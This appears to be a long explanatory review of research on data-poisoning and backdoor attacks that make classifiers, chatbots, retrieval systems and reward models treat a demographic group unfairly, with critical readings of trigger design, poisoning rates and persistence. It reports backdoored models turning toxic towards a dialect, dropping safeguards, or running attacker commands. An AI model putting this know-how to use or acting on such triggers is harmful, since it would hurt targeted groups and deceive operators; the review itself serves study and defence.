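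Across three models and two datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, which a routine test would show. Its effect on fairness varied widely. On one collection of online comments, the demographic parity gap of a standard language model rose from 1.5 to 2.0 points, a large relative increase but a tiny absolute one. The same attack on a model trained to reduce bias widened the gap from 1.1 to 10.3 points. As with the fairness rules that Van and colleagues attacked, training for fairness gave no protection here.

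BadFair builds on TrojFair, an attack from the same year by several of the same researchers. Zheng and colleagues wanted the TrojFair model to look untouched, and they tested it on one collection of face images and two of skin images. In one of the skin collections, where the target group was patients with dark skin, the trigger made the model label 93.6% of that group's images malignant, compared with 12.4% of images from lighter-skinned patients. Without the trigger, overall accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The triggered gap was between 50 and 66 points across all three collections.

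BadFair applied the design to text in 2024. The table shows Xue and colleagues' results for the comment filter. Gaps are in percentage points, and each attack used a poisoning rate of 15%.

| Filter | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 89.3% | 2.67 | 14.3 | 7.43 | no trigger |
| Flipped labels | 71.2% | 75.8 | 35.2 | 57.9 | no trigger |
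| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.87 | not given | not given | 0.42 |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.15 | 18.5 | 8.21 | 45.5 |

Any test that separated the groups would expose the flipped labels. Without the trigger, BadFair's figures are close to the unpoisoned filter's on three of the four measures. The fourth, the demographic parity gap, rose from 14.3 to 18.5 points. Someone with a trustworthy unpoisoned version might investigate that rise, but most operators have no such version, so a gap of 18.5 points would mean little to them.

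The pattern held when Xue and colleagues changed the model and the task. With Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, the comment filter's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, and the gap was 42.8 points when the trigger appeared. They created this backdoor by adjusting only the final layer, which makes the decision, without retraining the whole model. On a collection of tweets with women as the target group, the gap was between 49 and 56 points.

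### Is a 15% poisoning rate realistic?

The training set for the comment filter had 180,487 comments, so 15% is about 27,000. Whether someone could tamper with that many depends on their access to the data. Someone who only posts comments on a platform controls the text but not the labels, which moderators or paid annotators add later, so they would have to fool or recruit the annotators thousands of times. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a public dataset can change 15% of it with hardly more work than 1%, and their main risk is that a user compares the copy with the original.

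The results at lower rates are therefore more informative about what outsiders could do. At 1%, or roughly 1,800 comments, Xue and colleagues still measured a triggered gap of 22.6 points, and the untriggered gap was almost identical to the unpoisoned filter's. But the attack was much less selective, making the filter pass 82.2% of triggered comments about the target group and 42.3% of the others. On faces, 1% poisoning gave a gap of 28.8 points and a similar loss of selectivity. With few poisoned examples, the model seems to learn to respond to the trigger before it learns to limit that response to the target group.

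A higher poisoning rate did not always widen the gap. In the comment filter, a 5% rate produced a gap of 49.4 points, slightly more than a 15% rate did. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little.

### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Organisations that fine-tune a downloaded model often do so several times as their needs change. Earlier research on ordinary backdoors suggested that repeated fine-tuning gradually erases them, because new training overwrites what the model learned before. Luo and Shu tested whether a group-conditional backdoor could be designed to last.

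They used models that take an image and a question about it and reply in text. The main experiment used a model with 7 billion weights and a public collection of skin-lesion images, divided by body part into three stages. The target group was women, and the attacker's answer was "melanoma". They planted the backdoor in the first stage by poisoning 10% of the data, then trained the model on the other two stages, as a hospital might. They repeated this with three methods of updating a model and adapted the two earlier attacks for comparison. The table gives the accuracy gap, in points, when the trigger is present, with the range across the three methods.

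| Attack | At release | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49.2 | 28.0 to 32.6 | 27.6 to 33.0 |
| TrojFair | 64.3 | 14.1 to 21.0 | 8.8 to 10.1 |
| BadFair | 55.7 | 7.8 to 12.8 | 5.9 to 7.3 |

The older attacks were stronger at first but faded, while the new one weakened somewhat at the first update and then held steady. After two updates, the model was about 95% accurate on images without the trigger, with a gap of no more than 1.5 points between women and men.

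The lasting gap overstates how much of the harm to women persisted. At release, the model's accuracy on women's triggered images was only 11%. After two updates it was 61% to 65%, so the further training had undone more than half of the harm. The gap stayed near 30 points because accuracy on men's triggered images also rose, from 60% to more than 92%.

The attacker in this study has far more power than the one in BadFair. They choose the data and the model's design, run all of the initial training before publishing the model, and know roughly what kind of work it will later do. This fits a dishonest supplier of models, but we can learn little from it about an attacker who can only slip examples into another organisation's dataset. Luo and Shu also write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage", and it is unclear whether that includes the updates after release. If it does,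 the attacker had access that the threat model rules out, and the attack's persistence would be less impressive.

Several other results limit how far the finding reaches:

- On chest X-rays, the gap after two updates was only 13.7 to 15.3 points, in a model that was right about just 56% of images without the trigger.
- At release, the skin model had an untriggered gap of 8.4 points. A hospital that compared women and men before fine-tuning would have seen it, although the two older attacks left gaps of similar size, so the backdoor may not be the whole cause.
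- When Luo and Shu tested the attack on skin images from a different population of patients, the average gap for the main model was between 4.8 and 6.8 points.
- Results differed widely between models. After two updates, the gap was about 15 to 17 points in a model with 3 billion weights and about 70 in one with 1.3 billion.

The study gives reason to doubt that fine-tuning a downloaded model will remove a backdoor. However, all the tests asked the model to choose among known categories, so they don't show whether such a backdoor would last in a model that writes at length.

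### Who would supply the trigger?

The harm a backdoor does in real use depends on how often its trigger appears. If q is the share of the target group's inputs that contain it, and a is the rise in the group's error rate when it is there, the backdoor raises the group's overall error rate by

q × a.

The experiments above measure a, but q matters just as much, and with an artificial trigger it is zero until someone acts.

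In the comment filter example, people who want to post abuse can add the trigger themselves because they write the comments. An organised campaign could share the trigger string among its members. The victims are the people the comments are about, and they play no part in supplying the trigger.

In medicine and hiring, by contrast, the input comes from the person the attacker wants to harm, and no patient will add a strange pattern to their own scan. In TrojFair the trigger is a mark on the image or a faint overlay, and in Luo and Shu's attack it is a slight change across the whole image combined with words added to the question. Somebody would have to insert these between the camera and the model, which requires an insider or a compromised system. A person with that access could also alter the scan or the report directly. The backdoor would be harder to trace, but that is a small advantage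 for the extra effort.

An attacker doesn't have to add the trigger to inputs if it occurs naturally, because ordinary people supply it without knowing. In vision, the trigger can be a physical object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven objects that anyone can buy, and photographed volunteers with and without them to test the objects as triggers for face recognition. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker may not need to take photographs, because public image collections already contain many pictures in which a common object, such as a pair of jeans, appears beside other things. The attacker can make the object a trigger just by changing the labels on those pictures.

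Neither study targeted a group. But people in different groups wear and carry different things, so a backdoor that treats everyone with the trigger alike could still harm one group more than another. If the trigger were an object that older people use far more often than younger people, q would be higher for older people, and the model would make more errors on them.

In text, a mention of the group can be part of the trigger. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) added a short sentence praising a male actor to some film reviews, labelled those reviews negative, and trained models on the data to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. With 3% of the data poisoned, many of the models classed every positive review containing the sentence as negative. With 5%, two modern language models, BERT and RoBERTa, did so even when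 the sentence used a word of praise that had not appeared in the poisoned examples. When a program paraphrased the test sentences in one of the study's two datasets, these two models still misjudged roughly 30% to 40% of them.

Users can set off a trigger without knowing it, most clearly in image generators. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of everyday words as triggers. When a request contained both "Chinese" and "eating", for example, the model more often drew an old person. Across varied requests containing both words, the share of pictures showing an old person rose from 43.9% to 68.8%. The pictures still matched the request, so the user had no obvious reason to complain. The attack needed 400 poisoned images, which cost between $12 and $18 to make.

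One drawback of natural triggers for the attacker is that they tend to be weaker. In Liang and colleagues' tests, slight misspellings of a word for the group generally worked less well than rare strings of letters. When Xue and colleagues used a type of sentence structure as the trigger instead of inserted words, the triggered gap on the comment filter fell from 45.5 to 20.8 points.

A trigger that appears in ordinary use is also easier to detect, because it will appear in ordinary test data too. If a tenth of the target group's inputs contain the trigger and it raises the error rate on those inputs by 70 percentage points, the group's overall error rate rises by 7 points, in an audit as well as in real use. Requiring two common words together makes accidental triggering rarer, but one word alone can still have some effect. Naseh and colleagues trained a model to draw professors as women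 when a request contained both "professor" and "cinematic". With only one of the two words, the average share of female professors still rose from 15% to 49%.

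## Can language models be trained to disfavour a group?

Unfair treatment is harder to measure in a chatbot than in a classifier. A comment filter gives one of two answers, and its test set is labelled with the correct ones. Yavuz and Gursoy could measure their attack on film reviews by counting the positive reviews that a model classified as negative. A chatbot asked to comment on a job application could write thousands of acceptable answers, and there is no label to check them against. It can also treat somebody worse without getting any fact wrong, for example by being curt or suspicious.

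Researchers therefore replace the count of errors with a score. They send the model comparable requests for two groups, rate every answer for some quality such as toxicity, and compare the averages:

group gap = average score for the target group − average score for everyone else

The gap now depends on the scorer as well as the model. People can't read thousands of answers quickly, so the scorer is usually another model, which may have its own biases.

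A chatbot can recognise a group from a name that is common in one community, from a request about the group, or from a way of writing that may suggest where the user comes from. A way of writing can therefore act as a natural trigger, which members of the group supply whenever they write normally.

### Dialect as a trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tried this with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and compared it with Standard American English (SAE). Their attack happens during instruction tuning, when developers fine-tune a language model on requests paired with suitable answers to make it behave as an assistant. Developers often collect these pairs from users or online workers, so an outsider could contribute some.

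The clean pairs of requests and answers came from Dolly-15k, a public collection of about 15,000 pairs. To make the poisoned pairs, Abbas and colleagues had ChatGPT write requests in AAVE and toxic answers that matched one of ten stereotypes of Black Americans. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on mixtures of clean and poisoned pairs, then tested them on requests in AAVE and on the same requests in SAE. Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language, scored the answers. Higher scores mean more toxic answers, and the scale appears to run from 0 to 100.

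| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | 1B model: AAVE | 1B model: SAE | 3B model: AAVE | 3B model: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
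| 15,000 | 100 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model's toxicity score rose from 0.6 to 66.1 for African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and from 0.3 to 7.4 for Standard American English (SAE). At a poisoning rate of 5%, the larger model scored 35.07 for AAVE and 4.47 for SAE.

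Abbas and colleagues also conclude that even a small amount of poisoning makes models disproportionately toxic towards AAVE, and that larger models are more vulnerable. Their results support both claims only weakly. The larger model's scores for the two dialects differed by 4.5 points before any poisoning, and by less than that in four of its six poisoned versions. Its AAVE score was higher than the smaller model's at three of the six poisoning rates and lower at the other three. Poisoning also affected SAE, contrary to what they suggest. In the smaller model at a 5% poisoning rate, the scores for both dialects rose to nearly 40 times their original level.

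With 200 poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 4,000 to 15,000 nearly tripled the smaller model's AAVE score but cut the larger model's from 35.07 to 2.43. Abbas and colleagues suggest a complex interaction between model size and trigger, but chance may explain the difference. They give one figure per setting, with no range, and results can vary greatly between training runs. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, describes four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples but different random seeds. The backdoor worked 23% of the time in the weakest run and 99.7% in the strongest.

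Two models from other developers gave equally uneven results. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had toxicity scores of 10.78 for AAVE and 9.45 for SAE, so the attack barely distinguished between the dialects. At 1.31%, the scores were 19.95 and 0.55, so the attack was highly selective. A small Qwen model changed little until the rate reached 1.31%, when its AAVE score jumped from below 1 to 24.1 and its SAE score reached only 1.9. Qwen also sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

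The poison seems to have damaged the models' safeguards more generally. Unpoisoned Llama models refused requests for racist content, but the poisoned ones complied, often at the first attempt, and used slurs that did not appear in the poisoned data. However, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, as Abbas and colleagues note. It is unclear whether their unpoisoned models were fine-tuned the same way on clean data, so the poison may not have caused the whole change.

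### Could the scorers be biased?

If a chatbot answers African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in the same dialect, a scorer that is biased against the dialect could rate harmless answers as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019 that give good reason to worry about this. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in every one. Neither study tested Detoxify, but Detoxify is the same kind of tool.

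A comparison with the unpoisoned model removes some of this problem. Suppose that

measured gap = true gap + scorer's bias.

If the scorer's bias is the same for both models, subtracting the unpoisoned model's gap from the poisoned model's gap cancels it. This leaves 58.7 − 0.3 = 58.4 points for the smaller Llama model at 1.31% and 30.6 − 4.5 = 26.1 points for the larger model at 5%. A scorer that doubled the toxicity score of any text in AAVE couldn't explain gaps this large, because the AAVE scores were about eight or nine times the SAE scores. The subtraction fails if poisoning made the model write in AAVE more often, and gaps of a few points could easily come from the scorer.

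One alternative is to score text without a model. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) counted words from a list of offensive terms, out of concern that toxicity models would encode bias about the dialect. But a word list can't detect a politely worded insult, and Abbas and colleagues thought even Detoxify missed many of those.

They therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes in each answer and to rate its bias from 1 to 5. For the larger Llama model at 5% poisoning, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of answers and gave a bias score of 3.6. It judged only the answers to AAVE requests, so these results do not measure a gap between dialects. All the percentages in the study's text and tables are even numbers, which would fit a test of only 50 answers per setting.

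The judge also saw the user's request alongside the answer, which showed the user's dialect, and its instructions asked about bias towards Black people. This matters because language models judge speakers by their dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated AAVE speakers as more toxic, and 16 of 19 rated them as less intelligent. In 21 of the 24 poisoned versions that Abbas and colleagues tested, "unintelligent or lazy" was one of the two stereotypes that GPT-4o found most often.

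The stereotype GPT-4o found may really have been in the answers, since the poison contained it. The results for Qwen make this less certain. With four poisoned examples, Qwen's toxicity score for AAVE was slightly below the unpoisoned model's, yet GPT-4o reported stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's answers. With 200 poisoned examples, GPT-4o reported them in 38% or 42%. There is no corresponding figure for unpoisoned Qwen, so most of that 34% may have nothing to do with the attack. In a better test, the judge would rate answers to both dialects without seeing the requests, and people would check a sample.

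### When the model's builder is the attacker

A developer who wants a biased model can use as much poisoned training data as they like, whereas an outsider has to get it past the developer. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of developer in more than 1,000 evaluations in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. In their scenario, the developer fine-tunes an existing model to give slanted answers on a chosen topic while remaining useful for everything else, then publishes it on a model-sharing site.

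They compared syntactic triggers with semantic triggers. A syntactic trigger is one or more particular words that must appear in the request. A semantic trigger is a topic, however the user phrases the question, so anyone who asks about a group could set it off.

The main experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and three topics: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated how negative each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. The table gives the average score across the three topics for the basic version of each attack meant to make answers negative.

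| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Syntactic | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Syntactic | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Semantic | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Semantic | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Training on preference data | Semantic | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Semantic triggers were generally more effective at producing negative answers, but the comparison is not quite fair because the most consistent attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, used training answers from GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers written by the weaker Llama model itself. Das and colleagues think this explains much of Virtual Prompt Injection's advantage. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also used a semantic trigger, had no effect when 5% of the training data was poisoned and matched Virtual Prompt Injection only when all of it was.

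Making answers more positive was much harder. Llama 2 was already positive about all three topics, and no attack lowered the score below 0.10. This suggests that an attacker who wanted a polite chatbot to treat two groups differently would find it easier to make it hostile to one than kinder to the other.

Most of the backdoored models scored within 0.05 of the original model's 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so someone choosing a model by its exam results would have little reason to reject them. The two removal methods that Das and colleagues tried weakened the backdoors, but they either reduced performance or required extra computing.

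None of the three targets is a demographic group, and the scores measure hostility only towards the attacked topic, not towards similar ones. A backdoor against one politician that made the model hostile to all politicians would score just as well. The experiments show that a builder can plant hostility that depends on the subject of a question, but they don't establish how well that hostility could be confined to one group.

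### Biased answers from a document search

Many chatbots look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called an encoder turns the user's question into a list of numbers and finds the stored documents whose numbers are most similar. A language model then writes an answer based on those documents. An attacker who influences which documents are found can therefore bias the answers without changing the language model.

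Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, built such an attack, called BiasRAG. The attacker publishes a tampered encoder for others to download and later gets biased documents into the collection that the system searches, for instance through public websites that it copies. The encoder's training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_target + λ₁ · L_others + λ₂ · L_ordinary

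L_target is small when a question that contains the trigger and is about the target group ends up close to words expressing a stereotype. L_others is small when the trigger leaves questions about other groups close to relevant documents, and L_ordinary is small when questions about the target group that don't contain the trigger behave normally. These aims are nearly the same as those of Luo and Shu's group-conditional backdoor, but they apply to the search instead of the answer.

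Bagwe and colleagues counted an attack as successful when GPT-3.5's answer contained a word from a list of biased terms. They subtracted the rate at which an unattacked system gave such answers from the attack's success rate.

| Questions | Text generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, with trigger | 90.05% | 75.09% |
| Other groups, with trigger | 6.92% | 12.67% |
| Target group, without trigger | 22.02% | 15.19% |

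The attack mainly affected the group it targeted. When it aimed stereotypes at Jews, it succeeded on 85% of triggered questions about them, compared with 7% to 10% for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. When it targeted women, elderly people or African Americans, it succeeded on 72% to 76% of triggered questions about the targeted group. Both parts of the attack contributed, since in text generation it succeeded 61% of the time with the encoder alone and 59% with the documents alone.

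The attack was less well hidden than Bagwe and colleagues claim. More than a fifth of generated texts about the target group were biased even without the trigger, so an audit that compared groups could detect it. Bagwe and colleagues put the loss of usefulness at under 0.6%, but their tables show accuracy falling by 2.2 percentage points in text generation and 7.8 in question answering. The search also found the right document among its top five results 82% of the time, down from 90%.

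The 90% success rate also calls for some caution. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 59.2% for the attack with no defence in place, the same figure as for the version without a tampered encoder. In a comparison of language models, the rate for GPT-3.5 is 78.7%. Counting words is also a crude measure, since an answer that mentioned a stereotype in order to reject it would count as biased.

BiasRAG is one of several such attacks. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes another, called BRRA. It adds plausible but biased documents to the collection without changing the encoder, then adds the system's own biased answers as further documents. According to the survey, most current fairness attacks on these systems target a chosen group. But a gap in how a model treats different groups isn't good evidence of an attack if it appears after a developer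 adds document search, because *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval can make a model less fair even when the documents are clean.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Before instruction tuning, a language model learns during pre-training to predict text from a huge collection, mostly taken from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to it. Researchers used to describe the attacker's text as a percentage of this collection, and even 0.1% of a large model's training text is an enormous amount to write.

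The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more clean text, as developers normally do, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

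The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. *SilentCall* also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but more were needed. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000.

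None of these backdoors targeted a group. Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model needs to learn only one cue and the output doesn't have to make sense. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A backdoor that made one model switch from English to German weakened slowly when they continued training that model on clean text.

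Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), including several researchers at Anthropic, tested a harder behaviour through the whole training process in a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker, which again had nothing to do with demographic groups. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text, roughly 500,000 documents, and kept all later training clean. They counted the attack as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

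In their largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that a user might naturally mention, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed to make models produce gibberish, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

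Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect on a small model, but the same examples mixed with 100,000 similar clean ones produced the planted behaviour in 72% of replies to prompts with the trigger. The planted behaviour, answering in German, did not target a group, but the result means that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

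The closest evidence on hostility comes from instruction tuning, where Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples to give a chosen phrase, such as "Joe Biden", a negative association. The phrase could also be the name of a group. Using a dialect as the trigger is probably harder, because the model has to detect a pattern spread over many words without changing how it treats other users. Abbas and colleagues got their widest gap with 200 examples, but the same 200 had almost no effect on their larger model.

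## Can manipulated feedback plant a bias?

An attacker who wants to plant hostility through fine-tuning text has to supply the hostile answers. Preference data offer another method, because someone who controls the comparisons can change which existing answer is marked as better.

### What a comparison records

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives answer y to request x. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

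P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most popular of the methods without a reward model, uses the same loss. In place of r it puts β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much likelier the chatbot has become to write the answer than it was before this stage of training. The constant β sets the scale.

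Suppose someone asks how to prepare for a job interview. Answer A gives specific, accurate advice and adds that women are better at interviews than men. Answer B is vague and doesn't mention men or women. A rater chooses A because of the advice, but the dataset records only that the rater preferred A to B.

Now suppose the reward model looks at two features, good advice (h) and the remark about women (b):

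r = w_h · h + w_b · b

Answer A has both features and B has neither, so A leads by w_h + w_b. Setting (w_h, w_b) to (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) gives A the same 88% chance of winning, and therefore the same loss. If both weights start at zero, training on this pair raises them equally, and the reward model learns to reward the remark as much as the advice. Only pairs that include an answer with just one of the features, such as good advice with the remark against good advice without it, can correct this.

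An attacker can corrupt feedback-based training by reversing labels as an annotator, by voting on answers as an ordinary user, or by supplying a model whose better answers already contain the bias.

### Dishonest annotators

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an annotator who can reverse labels but can't write or edit answers. The attack, RankPoison, aimed to make a chatbot's answers longer, which raises the bill for customers who pay by length. It reversed 5% of the labels in a public collection of 330,000 comparisons, choosing pairs in which a much longer answer had lost and avoiding those that mattered most for teaching the reward model about safety. The table compares RankPoison with reversing the same number of labels at random among pairs where the longer answer had lost. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

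| Labels | Average length | Longer than the honest model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63.1 | not applicable | 7.4% |
| Random reversals | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

RankPoison lowered the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones by only about one percentage point, but the chatbot's harmful answers rose by a third. The attack was therefore harder to detect in the reward model than in the chatbot.

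Wang and colleagues let the attacker choose from the entire dataset, 5% of which is about 16,500 comparisons. Someone who manages the annotators or stores their work is more likely to have that much access than one annotator among hundreds.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models trained with DPO. In one attack, they rewrote the winning answers in 3% of comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger to the requests. When the trigger appeared, mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were generally more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another. Results also varied by target within a single model. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points but mentions of Tesla by only 6.

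The other attack reversed labels to make answers worse in one quality at a time, again only when a trigger appeared. With 5% of comparisons poisoned, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12. Because the results varied so much, the fact that an attacker can plant a brand name is weak evidence about how easily one could plant hostility to a group.

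Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison and fitted the formula

log f = a · s + b,

where f is how often the planted name appears and s is the poisoned share of the data. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their fitted values suggest otherwise. An extra percentage point of poison multiplies mentions by between 1.8 and 6.2, whereas an extra tenth of a point raises them by only 6% to 20%.

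### How many comparisons does an attacker need?

Two groups of theorists have tried to answer this with proofs. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds new comparisons to an honest dataset in order to produce a chosen target behaviour. For a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, they proved that the smallest successful attack needs no more than about

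(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28

added comparisons. Here n is the number of honest comparisons, ‖ω‖ is the size of the reward weights that would produce the target behaviour, and λ is a training setting that discourages large weights. The number grows in proportion to the honest data. However, this is an upper limit, so it shows how many comparisons are enough and leaves open whether a cleverer attacker could manage with fewer.

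For DPO they also proved a lower limit, which rises with the square of the distance between the chatbot's starting weights and the weights the attacker wants. But the limit subtracts n, so for a large honest dataset it can fall below zero and become uninformative. They also found that the further the target weights are from the starting weights, the better DPO resists the attack relative to training with a reward model.

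Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, turned to the annotator who can only reverse existing labels. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's preferences.) In a simplified version of DPO, they showed that reversing one label changes the overall direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever stage the training has reached. Let g be the pull that the honest data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants. The reversals have to cancel g, and each can contribute at most 2β, so

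number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β.

Honest comparisons that contradict the attacker's aim increase g, but comparisons about unrelated matters may not. A bias against a group that rarely comes up in the data could therefore take few reversals to plant. If none of the dataset's pairs differ in how they treat the target group, then in this simplified model no number of reversals can teach a bias against that group.

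Both proofs assume that the attacker knows all the data and that the models are far simpler than a chatbot. They are more useful for showing what makes an attack harder than for predicting a number.

### Users who vote on answers

Many companies also train on votes from ordinary users, who can't choose the chatbot's words. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker asks the chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears.

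The researchers simulated the records an attack would produce instead of attacking a live service. Of the 2,000 examples in their dataset, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary public collection. They trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, a method based on votes for or against single answers. They then tested it with two-choice and open-ended questions.

| Planted content | Two choices, before | Two choices, after | Open-ended, after |
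|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | 5% | 65% | no clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | no clear effect |
| Insecure program code | not given | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed. Adding more ordinary data gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes don't counteract the poison because they concern other subjects. This explanation fits the formula from Yang and colleagues.

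Planted facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues think strengthening something a model already does is easier than overriding what it knows. If they are right, a stereotype a model has already learned from the web might be easier to bring out than a new falsehood, but they did not test any stereotypes.

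The training method mattered a great deal. With DPO, the model chose the planted claim about the imaginary animal in only 11% of two-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%. A lone attacker would also need the company to train on about 200 of their votes, and the experiments did not include the filters that a company might apply before training.

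### A bias attached to good answers

The third kind of attack does not require dishonest raters. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) started with a model whose better answers were also biased, then had raters compare its answers. Raters who judged only quality chose the biased answers, so training reinforced the bias along with the quality, as in the interview example.

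In the main experiment, the "bias" was just a habit of using the word "AI". Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on answers to requests containing a common phrase. Some answers were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and never used it. The researchers deliberately built this link between bias and quality into the model, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such a link.

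They then had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 requests. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model standing in for human raters, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they paired the best with the worst. Only the best answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so a preference for the word itself did not cause this gap. Twenty human raters produced a similar pattern, with 36.1% and 1.3%.

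The reward model trained on these pairs became biased toward the word "AI". When given new pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one containing the word higher 76.9% of the time.

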